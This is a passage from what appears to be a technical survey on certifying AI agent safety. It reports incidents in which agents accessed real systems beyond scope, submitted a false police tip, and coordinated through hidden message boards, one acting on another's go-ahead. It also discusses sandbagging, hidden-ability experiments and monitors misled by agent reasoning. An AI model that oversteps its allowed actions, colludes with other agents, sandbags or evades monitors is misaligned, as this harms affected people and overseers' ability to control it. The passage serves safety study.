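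Another approach starts from a minimum probability that each turn is safe. If that probability is at least 99% whatever happened earlier in the conversation, then ten turns are all safe with a probability of at least 90%, but for 200 turns the guarantee drops to 13%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to reduce this drop. It groups the states of a conversation into modes, based on a numerical representation of the text, and separately bounds the risk within a mode and the risk of moving between modes. It also models how the margin of safety changes from turn to turn.

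In experiments on six models, measured safety was higher than the certified minimum. A valid guarantee must pass this check, but a very loose one would pass it too. The guarantee also holds only if the modes cover the states that the conversation will reach. This is harder to show for an agent that reads unfamiliar web pages than for a chatbot that discusses a limited range of subjects.

The importance-sampling method of Angell and colleagues, which estimates the probability of rare harmful answers, covers only single questions so far. They explain that extending it to conversations requires a model of how users respond to intermediate answers. The correction formula would still work, because the probabilities of the user's replies are the same for the original model and the altered copy and so cancel out. But someone has to produce those replies and, for an agent, the responses of every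 website and program it uses. If these are unrealistic, the estimate will be accurate only for those simulated conditions.

### Checking whether a new version got worse

A lab that changes its agent often may not want to repeat the full test each time. Software developers use regression tests to check whether a change has broken something that used to work. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts these tests to agents, which can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. The result can be pass, fail, or "inconclusive", which means there were too few runs to tell.

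Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. By the standard formula, that is enough to distinguish 80% from a known earlier rate of 90%. If the lab also has to measure the old version, it needs roughly 210 runs of each version. At $5 to $15 per complex run, one check of 50 scenarios with 100 runs each costs $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj's own experiments cost much less, at $227 for 7,605 runs with five models, or about three cents per run. They covered three scenarios, in online shopping, customer support and programming.

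A lab can save money by stopping a test as soon as the evidence is sufficient, which reduced the number of runs by 78% in these experiments. This helps when failures are common, but it doesn't shorten a failure-free test for rare ones. Showing that the failure rate is at most 3 in 10,000 takes about 10,000 sessions without a failure, however often the lab checks the results. Detecting that a known rate of 3 in 10,000 had doubled would take roughly 40,000 sessions.

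Bhardwaj also compresses the record of each run, including the tools used and the structure of the output, into a short list of numbers. Comparing these "fingerprints" detected 86% of changes in behavior in a setting where comparing success rates detected none. A changed fingerprint is a good reason to test again, but it doesn't show whether the new behavior is harmful. If the fingerprint stays the same, that is weak evidence about B, because a failure in one session out of 10,000 barely affects the average.

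These results apply only to the scenarios the tester chose. Bhardwaj proposes analyzing recorded sessions from real use at no extra cost. This would cover a wider range of situations, but only those that the actions of the agent's old version led to.

### Simulated environments and the real internet

A long test needs an environment that responds to the agent. The lab can simulate one, which may differ from reality, or connect the agent to real systems, which the agent may harm. Several incidents in 2026 showed how differently agents can behave when the boundary between simulated and real systems is unclear.

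Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. In these tests, the model had to find hidden data on a practice network. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines online. Anthropic later found a seventh run, from January 2026, among transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. Each of the seven runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

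Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000, but a lab could not certify that as a failure rate, because four of the six were runs of the same exercise and the average depends on how many of the other runs offered a similar opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a much higher rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise. In nine of them, or 21%, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organizations. The two rates involve different models, tasks and definitions of harm, so the environment alone doesn't explain the gap, but a lab could not safely have used either rate to predict the other.

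Pre-release tests had not revealed behavior this severe. In the September assessment, Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its scope. Repeating the existing tests would not have covered that combination. Anthropic has since added such an exercise and thinks other gaps probably remain.

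The assessment also reexamined an incident in which an internal research model stopped its attack when it realized that its target was real. Anthropic's July report had cautiously treated this as a possible sign that more advanced models respond better. When researchers restarted the model from points in the same session, it continued the attack in most of the repeats, so the original outcome may have been luck. A lab that finds a near miss in a long session can learn much more by rerunning the session from the critical step than by reading only the original record.

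Re-creating an incident in simulation does not fully show how a model would behave in reality. In a simulation of one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. In a real environment, they might have stopped, or they might have wrongly concluded that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 did. For this reason, Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

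The same mistaken reasoning can mislead a grader. Anthropic checked whether one of its monitors, a language model that reviews session records, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when it could read the reasoning behind them, and about 50% when researchers removed that reasoning. The claim that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too. A lab that tests its grader on cases without such justifications will overestimate how many failures the grader catches when the agent's reasoning contains them.

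Testing agents on real websites exposes them to situations that testers didn't have to invent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms or worked around restrictions on real sites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that one page was about an unsolved killing and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained no description. The police marked the tip as spam and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting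 it "unacceptable".

The instructions for that test prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A grader that checked only for the forbidden actions might have passed the session. Random selection produced a case that whoever wrote the rules had not foreseen, as random testing should, but a real police department bore the consequences. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. This makes the tests safer, but testers must now simulate or record the situations that the live web used to provide.

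OpenAI's incident is another reason for a certificate to define precisely which agent it covers. The models in that test ran without many of the safeguards in customers' versions. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, adding the software and standing instructions of its ChatGPT product reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor that could exceed 100. A failure rate measured on the bare model may therefore be far too high for the product, and if the product passed a test, that would be weak evidence about how the same model behaves in a research environment.

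### Many copies acting together

OpenAI had intended the agents in the Hugging Face incident to work on separate tasks without contact, but they found a way to leave messages for each other. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and sometimes adopted each other's goals. One agent recognized that it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Other agents read the messages and refused to take part.

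When agents can influence each other, their sessions are no longer independent trials. If one discovery can change the behavior of every copy, a batch of 10,000 connected sessions may amount to a single trial, and one clean trial supports a ceiling of only 95% on the failure rate. Dependence also changes what a failure rate means in use. With a billion sessions a year, a rate of 3 in 10,000 could mean 300,000 scattered failures annually. In the extreme case, it could mean a 3-in-10,000 chance each year that all billion sessions fail together, and no failures otherwise. The expected number of failures is the same, but a customer or regulator would prepare for the two cases differently.

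Testing copies separately leaves out the messages they would receive from each other. Suppose each session with B leads, on average, to R further sessions with B. If R is below 1, each original failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total, including itself. That total is 2 at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9, where the ceiling of 3 in 10,000 for isolated sessions becomes 3 in 1,000. If R is 1 or more, the behavior can keep spreading until there are no more agents to reach.

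A lab can expose a well-behaved agent to messages from a misbehaving one and see whether its behavior changes. Anthropic did this in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, where the agent could find notes from other agents explaining how to carry out the attack. None of the eight ordinary Claude models did so. A version trained to exploit flaws in its tasks for a higher score attacked in 38% of runs, so the simulation could bring out the behavior in at least one model. The margin of error around the 38% corresponds to about 50 runs. If each ordinary model had as many runs, zero attacks would support an upper bound of about 6% on its attack rate in this simulation. The result is also limited because the models knew they were in a cybersecurity test and the notes came from one simulated message board.

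If customers will run copies in groups, the lab should test groups and count each group as one trial. With 100 copies per group, the example's 10,000 sessions would give 100 trials and a ceiling of 3% per group. If the lab instead certifies isolated sessions, isolation becomes a condition of the certificate, and the lab has to keep checking for it. At OpenAI, an internal team noticed agents using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about it. They had the affected system rebuilt, which erased the messages, and within days the agents had set up a new board.

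## Ruling out an ability the tests did not bring out

The ceilings so far limit how often an agent does B. For some dangers, a regulator will want to know whether the agent can do B at all, such as breaking into a company's network without human help. A lab that saw no break-ins during testing can say that its agent did not break in. If the test sessions resembled ordinary use, the lab can add that the agent does not break in by default, or at least no more often than the ceiling allows. Saying that the agent cannot break in is a much stronger claim, because the agent may have the ability but have had no reason to use it.

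Inability claims make sense only for things that are hard to do, so the lab in the example can drop that claim for B. An agent with an email tool and access to customers' data can email that data to an outside address.

### What other people can add to a model

A claim that a model lacks an ability has to remain true whatever other people later do with the model. The elicitation techniques listed by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) include better prompts, added tools, choosing the best of several answers, software that guides the model through a task, and groups of copies that criticize each other's work. If outsiders can obtain the model's weights, the claim also has to account for further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test brought out and what a determined user could bring out.

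This gap can be large even if the only change is the number of tokens the agent may use per attempt. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests of models already on the market, run jointly with the company Irregular. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, so a user with modest means could afford many.

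A later analysis, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, measured how long hacking tasks can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. For the best models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a lab considered a model dangerous once it could handle ten-hour tasks, it would have judged the best models dangerous only when it tested them with the larger budget.

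A score that is still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound on the model's ability. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found no plateau as computation increased. On a health benchmark, by contrast, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. Such a plateau is good evidence that more tokens won't help, but better tools or further training might still.

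### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues in *Severity as a basic concept in philosophy of statistics* (2024) that people have evidence for a claim C only to the extent that it passes a test that "would probably have found C flawed, just if it is". She calls this probability the severity of the test. By the same rule, *An Error-Statistical Philosophy of Evidence* (Mayo, 2004) treats failing to detect an error as a good sign that it is absent only if the test would very probably have detected it if it were present.

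If the lab's 10,000 sessions are independent and the grader is perfect, they are a severe test of the ceiling of 3 in 10,000, because any higher rate would have shown up with a probability of at least 95%. But if the sessions consist of ordinary office work, they hardly test the claim that the agent is unable to break into a network. They would look much the same whether or not it could, so running another million of them would not help.

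Mayo also requires an audit of how a result came about, since researchers who keep trying can nearly always produce an impressive effect. In ability tests, a lab that hopes to find nothing can instead improve its chances by trying less hard, so it should decide in advance how much effort to make.

Like a confidence level, a severity of 90% does not mean that the claim is 90% likely to be true. Mayo distinguishes a claim that is highly probable from one that is "highly well-probed", and most of her work concerns the second. Others want to connect the two, and *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) takes a Bayesian approach. A regulator deciding on a release probably needs both the severity and the probability. Calculating the probability from the severity requires a starting probability and the test's false-alarm rate.

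### Two rates

Kaur supplies the calculation. Let q₁ be the chance that a procedure finds the ability in a model that has it, and q₀ the chance that it reports the ability in a model that lacks it. A clean result then multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by

(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

For an inability claim, q₁ is Mayo's severity. The attack success rates that testers publish correspond to q₁ at best, and leave out q₀. In one of Kaur's examples, a procedure succeeds against 90% of the models it should catch and 85% of those it shouldn't. Five independent clean campaigns with it lower the odds 7.6-fold. The expert attackers in the earlier example, with rates of 90% and 10%, lowered them ninefold in one campaign. A lab could advertise a 90% success rate for either.

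q₀ depends on what counts as success. False alarms are much more likely when a grader has to judge whether a written answer would really help an attacker than when the model has to retrieve a hidden file from a practice network, which it can hardly do by mistake.

Both rates apply to whole campaigns, since a campaign counts as one trial. Suppose a lab runs one campaign of 100 prompts with a q₁ of 90% and no false alarms. If the odds were even beforehand, a clean result leaves a 9% probability that the model has the ability. If the lab instead treats the prompts as 100 independent trials with a 5% chance of success each, it gets 0.6%, which is far too low. To count a second trial, Kaur requires the lab to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

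### What ten positive controls can support

The lab can measure q₁ on positive controls. Suppose its procedure finds the ability in nine out of ten controls and never reports it falsely. With q₁ estimated at 90%, a clean result lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to about 9%, as above. But with only ten controls, the exact 95% confidence interval for q₁ starts at 55.5%, and at that value the probability after a clean result is 31%.

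| Result on the positive controls | Value used for q₁ | Probability of the ability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 found, taken at face value | 90% | 9% |
| 9 of 10 found, low end of the interval | 55.5% | 31% |
| 10 of 10 found, low end of the interval | 69.2% | 24% |
| 69 of 69 found, low end of the interval | 94.8% | 5% |

"Never falsely" also needs evidence. If it means no false alarms on ten models that lack the ability, the interval for q₀ reaches 30.8%, and the 31% in the table becomes 39%. Such models are also hard to find, because the lab would have to know that they lack the ability, which is what it is trying to establish in the first place. It may have to use much smaller models instead.

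All of these figures start from even odds that the model has the ability. If the lab had good reason to put the chance at only 10%, a clean result with a q₁ of 90% would lower it to about 1%. If the lab had put the chance at 80%, the same result would lower it only to 29%.

Repeating the campaign may help less than the formula suggests. If each campaign independently misses the ability in one out of ten models that have it, a second clean campaign lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 9% to 1%. But if every campaign misses the same one in ten, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 9%. The lab can investigate this by running the procedure twice on the control that it missed.

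The controls may also not resemble the model under test. Ten versions of one base model are not ten independent controls, for the same reason that 25 variants of a scenario are not 25 independent sessions. For an ability that no model has yet shown, the lab has no real positive control and has to use models with a related ability. Kaur also notes that if the model under test behaves differently because it suspects a test, the q₁ measured on the controls is too high.

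A rough calculation indicates the size of this last effect. Suppose a model that has the ability has a 20% chance of hiding it so well that the procedure would succeed only one time in ten, and otherwise resembles the controls, with a q₁ of 90%. The overall q₁ is then 74%, and the clean result leaves a 21% probability that the model has the ability, instead of 9%. To justify the 20% and the one in ten, the lab would have to study models that hide abilities.

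### Experiments with hidden abilities

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. In December 2025, AISI reported that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but saw no evidence yet that they did it on their own. Because natural cases are rare, researchers train models to hide an ability and then check whether testers can find it.

Most of these experiments use password-locked models, which appeared in 2024 and perform well on certain tasks only if the input contains a particular password. Good performance with the password proves that the ability is present, so the model can serve as a positive control. Training on a few good demonstrations of the task was usually enough to bring out the ability in the early models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, also largely worked on them. However, *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and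 colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning failed on models trained to resist it, while training on demonstrations quickly recovered the ability.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) put human testers in a more realistic position. A red team at AISI prepared five models, two that underperformed on some tasks and three that were harmless. A blue team that did not know which were which had 160 person-hours to examine the models without training them, then another 80 in which it could also train them. A classification counted as correct if the blue team put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for an underperforming model, or at 50% or less for a harmless one.

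| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on one task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that only Cedar, one of the two underperforming models, was fit for release. It had flagged the other underperforming model and all three harmless ones, so at face value a flag was evidence that a model was harmless. Five models are far too few to estimate q₁ and q₀, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, and the scoring rule probably led the team to exaggerate its probabilities. Still, nobody could base a certificate on this performance. One reason for the false alarms was that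 the testers expected too much of Yew, a small model padded to look larger, whose poor results were genuine.

Training recovered the hidden performance much better than the team's verdicts suggest. Training on one correct demonstration of a task brought Cedar above the level its password unlocked. The team ran out of time to try this with Oak on the relevant task, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. The same kind of training also raised Baobab's score on one test by 10 points, which is why the team kept suspecting Baobab, a harmless model.

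For an inability claim, though, that increase counts even if the lab doesn't know why the model scored badly at first. If one demonstration raises a harmless model's score by ten points, users could presumably do the same, so the lab should certify the higher score. The exception is when the demonstration reveals the answer. In a tic-tac-toe task, the opponent always played the same way, so most models could reach nearly 100% by copying the winning moves.

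The method worked reliably only when the demonstration came from the task being tested. Training on other tasks did not reveal selective underperformance, and training the models not to refuse requests recovered nothing. The demonstrations also came from a stronger model. A lab testing its most capable system has no stronger model, so people would have to write the demonstrations, which they can't do for a task that nobody knows how to do. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals. Both of their underperforming models came from the same base model.

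Later work has recovered hidden abilities without any training. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, changed the internal activations of three small models while they answered easy science questions. This recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs across three ways of making the models underperform, with a median recovery of 96%. It failed completely on a fourth way, but a second method worked there. A tester who had tried the first method only on the first three kinds would have measured a q₁ of about 85%, which would not have held for the fourth. Both methods also relied on seeing the model with its ability switched on, which testers of an unfamiliar model can't count on. The exact password mattered surprisingly little to the second method, though.

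Methods for detecting underperformance have had mixed results. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* reports that adding random noise to a model's weights makes ordinary models steadily worse but can improve underperforming ones, and calls this pattern a reliable signal. Taylor and colleagues got ambiguous results when they tried a similar technique after their game. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that detectors trained on internal activations vary from model to model and perform poorly on kinds of deception they were not trained on.

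### The inability argument

Structured arguments for a system's safety, known as safety cases, often rest on inability. The argument has four premises:

1. Causing the harm requires a certain ability.
2. A model that has this ability and uses it fully will succeed at certain test tasks.
3. The lab's testing brought out everything the model can do.
4. The model failed at the tasks.

If all four premises are true, the model cannot cause the harm. The fourth is a test result. The first two can fail, as when outside reviewers showed that severe harm does not always require the stealth that Google DeepMind had measured. Even where experts agree on the tasks, the argument depends on the third premise, and the test result can't support it, because the model would fail the same tasks whether it lacked the ability or the lab had failed to bring it out.

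Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find a gap of this kind in a published framework for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks. The framework supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence, without the argument safety engineers would expect for why that evidence is sufficient. More generally, they object to developers presenting a system as safe on the grounds that no problem could be found with it. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and test flights without a crash are only part of the case for their safety.

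A lab can weaken the third premise by claiming only that its testing came within a certain distance of what the model can do, and then leave a margin of that size. In AISI's hacking tests, 20 times as many tokens allowed the best models to handle tasks seven times as long. If a lab sets its danger threshold at ten-hour tasks and wants to allow for another twentyfold increase, its model should handle tasks no longer than about 1.4 hours in the test. This is only a rough guide, since the trend may not continue and the margin accounts only for extra tokens.

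The lab can also look for reasons to expect the ability to be missing. Feakins and colleagues suggest drawing on decisions made during development, such as changes to training that limit a model's knowledge of chemical or biological weapons. If such evidence justified a starting probability of 10% instead of 50% that the model has the ability, a clean campaign would lower it to less than 5%, even with the pessimistic q₁ of 55.5%. But the evidence has to be good, because a shallow attempt to make a model forget something may only teach it to underperform, as Taylor and colleagues point out. The lab would then have hidden the ability from its own tests.

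Finally, a lab can limit the claim to specified people and resources. If it keeps the weights private and offers no further training, it can restrict the claim to the prompts, tools and budgets available to its customers. The claim would then not cover anyone who stole the weights. Once a lab publishes the weights, the claim must also cover further training.

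## Proving a property for every input

So far, the lab has drawn every conclusion from what its agent did in tests. A proof starts from how a system computes its outputs and covers every input in a stated set, including untested ones. In a small example from the talk *Provably Safe AI*, researchers used an automated tool to turn the algorithm a network had learned for adding numbers into a Python program. They then used the verification language Dafny to prove that this program adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the training data. Testing could never have shown this, because there are infinitely many numbers.

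The proof applies to the extracted program, so a developer who wants the guarantee must run that program instead of the network. This is possible only for abilities that can be written as readable code. As *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out, a physicist could typically program a rocket-steering algorithm they had discovered, but not the image processing they use to recognize their own mother. Much of what a language model does is probably as hard to write down as recognizing a face, so many verification methods work on the network itself.

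### Calculating with ranges

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations, and one can carry them out on ranges instead of single numbers. This method is interval bound propagation. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), with output y = h₁ + h₂.

These neurons, which output zero whenever their total is negative, are called ReLUs. Suppose that an output above 1.5 is unsafe and that each input can be any number from 0.4 to 0.6. Then x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. The same holds for h₂, so y lies between 0 and 0.4. Since 0.4 is below 1.5, this proves that the network is safe on all of the infinitely many inputs in this range.

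If the inputs can range from 0 to 1, the same steps give a range of 0 to 1 for each neuron and 0 to 2 for y, which doesn't rule out an unsafe output. In fact, y never exceeds 1, because h₁ and h₂ can't both be positive. The calculated range is too wide because the method treats the neurons separately. The method is sound, meaning that the true range always lies inside the calculated one, but it can fail to prove a true property.

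Cutting the inputs into smaller ranges helps. Halving the range of each of the two inputs gives four boxes, and the calculation gives a ceiling of 1 in each. But with 1,000 inputs, halving every range gives 2^1000 boxes. An exact method can instead split the problem by whether each neuron is on or off, but the number of cases doubles with every neuron. Good programs discard most cases early. Still, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every such network exists only if P equals NP.

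*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) describes two difficulties that language models add. The first is that exact solvers can't handle deep transformers, the type of network behind these models, and the errors in range calculations accumulate from layer to layer until the result is uninformative. In the small network above, one layer made the range twice as wide as it should be. If each of 50 layers did the same, the range would be about 10^15 times too wide. The second difficulty is choosing the set of inputs. For an image classifier, researchers often take all images that differ from a given one by a small change in each pixel. Text has no equivalent set, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

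### A certificate around one input

Randomized smoothing avoids range calculations by treating the network as a black box. The user adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and takes a majority vote. Noisy copies of two nearby inputs look much alike, so the vote can change only gradually as the input changes. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the classifier answers "safe" on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the vote then remains "safe" for every input within the distance

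R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Moving the input by a distance d can lower the share of "safe" answers to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ) at worst, and this reaches one half when d equals R.

The user has to estimate p by sampling. If the classifier labels all 299 noisy copies "safe", the 95% lower bound on p is 99%, for which Φ⁻¹ is 2.33. With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.58. The result covers every input within that distance, but the estimate behind it could be wrong in 5% of cases. The result also applies to the majority vote, not to the original classifier. Kezins and colleagues note that developers have to retrain the classifier with noise for the method to work.

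Researchers have adapted smoothing to text by changing tokens or the vectors that represent them. But each certificate covers only inputs close to one known input. Even if the lab certified all 10,000 of its test sessions this way, a customer's session could easily fall outside what the certificates cover.

### How far proofs reach into language models

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) holds the prompt fixed and considers every answer the model could give. Its program builds a tree of possible answers, token by token, always working on the most probable text not yet settled. If that text is unfinished, the program runs the model to get the probabilities of all next tokens. If it is complete, a fixed program checks whether it is acceptable. If the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 60% and the unacceptable ones 15%, the probability of an acceptable answer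 is certain to lie between 60% and 85%, because the unsettled 25% could turn out acceptable or unacceptable. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration settles everything above a given probability in fewer runs of the model.

Wadhwa and colleagues applied this to five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 adversarial prompts for each of three tasks: completing insecure code, continuing toxic texts, and supplying email addresses that might come from a leaked collection. Each prompt in the first two tasks took about two minutes. On the toxicity task, the lower and upper bounds were 21 to 39 percentage points apart on average, depending on the model. They classed a prompt as safe if at least 90% of the probability fell on acceptable answers. Qwen3-4B did best, with 142 of the 300 toxicity prompts proved safe, and Llama-3.3-70B had one.

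A 10% chance of a bad answer is more than 300 times the lab's ceiling of 3 in 10,000. To prove that ceiling for a single prompt, the program would have to leave less than 3 in 10,000 of the probability unsettled. Answers in these experiments were also at most 16 or 32 tokens long. The number of possible continuations grows with each token, so the program is far from able to handle a session of 200 steps.

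The method is better at proving that a model is unsafe. On toxicity, it proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a program that sampled answers and added up the probabilities of the different ones. But that comparison required certainty from the sampling program. If most answers to a prompt are toxic, a few dozen samples and an ordinary confidence bound would also show that the prompt is risky.

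Wadhwa and colleagues combine their proofs with random sampling to cover more than one prompt. They draw prompts from a stated distribution, verify each, and calculate a confidence bound on the share that is risky. For every model, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of prompts in the email task had a more than 10% chance of producing a leaked address. To certify safety this way, a lab would have to count every undecided prompt as risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxicity, undecided prompts alone make up more than half the sample.

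They also tried the method on models that write out their reasoning before answering. They sampled a piece of reasoning, held it fixed and bounded the probabilities of the answers that could follow. In the coding task, when the reasoning contained a secure draft, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other, which a grader that read only the reasoning would have missed.

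The tree search in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* also starts from one fixed prompt, but it gives only a lower bound on the probability of harm. The search favors branches whose internal activations resemble those of harmful answers. Whenever it finds a harmful answer, it adds that answer's probability to a running total, which can never exceed the true probability of harm, however poor the search. For one request to Llama-3.2-3B, the total was about 4 in 10 million, while the upper bound from the same amount of ordinary sampling was about 5%. The true probability could lie anywhere between these bounds, which differ by a factor of more than 100,000. A lower bound can disprove the claim that a model never gives a harmful answer, but it can't support a claim of safety.

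Kezins and colleagues tried to verify guardrail classifiers, which are models that flag harmful text. They fed 10,000 toxic texts into each classifier and recorded its last internal state, a list of numbers from which the final step calculates a score. Then they drew a box around these states and calculated the lowest score anywhere in it. This calculation is exact because the final step is a single neuron. All three classifiers failed because every box contained a point the classifier would not flag.

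That failure is less revealing than it seems. Some of the toxic texts used to draw the boxes already had scores as low as 0.002, so running the classifiers on those texts would have exposed the problem. A box also contains many points that no text produces. Kezins and colleagues therefore also tried bell-shaped regions, and calculated what share of each region the classifier would flag. At the threshold that balanced missed texts against false alarms, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for BERT, another small model. But on test texts, GPT-2 was right only 80% of the time and Llama 98.5%. Since GPT-2 had the higher share but the lower accuracy, the shares may reflect how well a bell curve fits each model's states as much as how well the classifier works.

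| Work | What the result covers | Models | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Every answer of up to 16 or 32 tokens to one prompt | 4 to 70 billion parameters | Bounds 21 to 39 points apart on average for toxicity |
| *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* | Harmful answers to one prompt, from below only | Small Llama models and Phi-4 | Mostly below 1 in a million, against sampling ceilings of 4% to 28% |
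| Kezins and colleagues | Every point in a region of the last internal state | BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B | Every box failed; 55% to 90% of bell-shaped regions passed |

None of these results covers every prompt a user might send. Researchers can address broader questions if they accept estimates based on a model's internals instead of proofs.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Even a proof about every output would not tell a customer what those outputs do in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to include the world in the proof. Their approach has three components:

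- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a specification, which states precisely which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or bounds the probability that it does not

For the lab's agent, the world model would describe what the email tool does and which addresses belong to outsiders. The specification would define what counts as private data and where it may go. The verifier could examine the agent as a whole, or it could check each action before it takes effect, which wouldn't require anyone to understand the network.

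Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and consider levels 8 to 10 strong enough. Improvised testing is at level 1 and a standard set of tests is at level 2. Level 9 requires a bound that the true probability of failure never exceeds, and level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof. A 95% confidence bound from a clean test does not reach level 9, because the true probability sometimes exceeds it.

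The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. For the lab's sessions of 200 steps, an ε of 1 in 10,000 gives 98%, which leaves a risk of up to 2% per session. That is far more than the 3 in 10,000 that the lab can already claim for its test source. Matching that figure would require a world model that is wrong no more than about once in 670,000 steps.

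Critics think no such world model is available for the harms that matter most. Physics, chemistry and biology do not come with a complete set of rules from which a program could derive the effects of an action. Even with such rules, the program would need accurate data about the current state of the world. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that some of these proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and points out that scientists still don't know what much of human RNA does.

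Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that an AI system would have to predict the world well to carry out a complicated dangerous plan reliably, so accurate models must be possible. But the system would only need to predict the course of one plan that works, while a proof has to cover everything the system might do. The second, more convincing reply is that any strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The lab's linking assumption, for instance, is as open to doubt as a world model and much vaguer.

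Defenders also reply that the guarantee need not be absolute, since the definition allows a bound on the probability of harm. Critics answer that a modest bound does little against the gravest threats. Suppose someone proved that a DNA synthesis machine has at most a 1% chance of producing a dangerous pathogen on any one attempt. An attacker with 100 independent attempts could still have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The critics also suspect that proving even a 50% bound would take nearly as detailed a model of the world as proving near-certainty.

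The value of the defenders' concession depends on the harm. A proof that B occurs in at most one session in a million would be very valuable to the lab, because that bound is 300 times lower than the best one from the clean test.

### A bound when nobody knows the right world model

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, allow for uncertainty about the world model itself. Their checker keeps a list of theories about how the world works and updates the probability of each as observations come in. Before the agent acts, the checker calculates how likely harm is under each theory. Suppose three theories remain:

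| Theory | Probability after the observations | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 1 in 100,000 |
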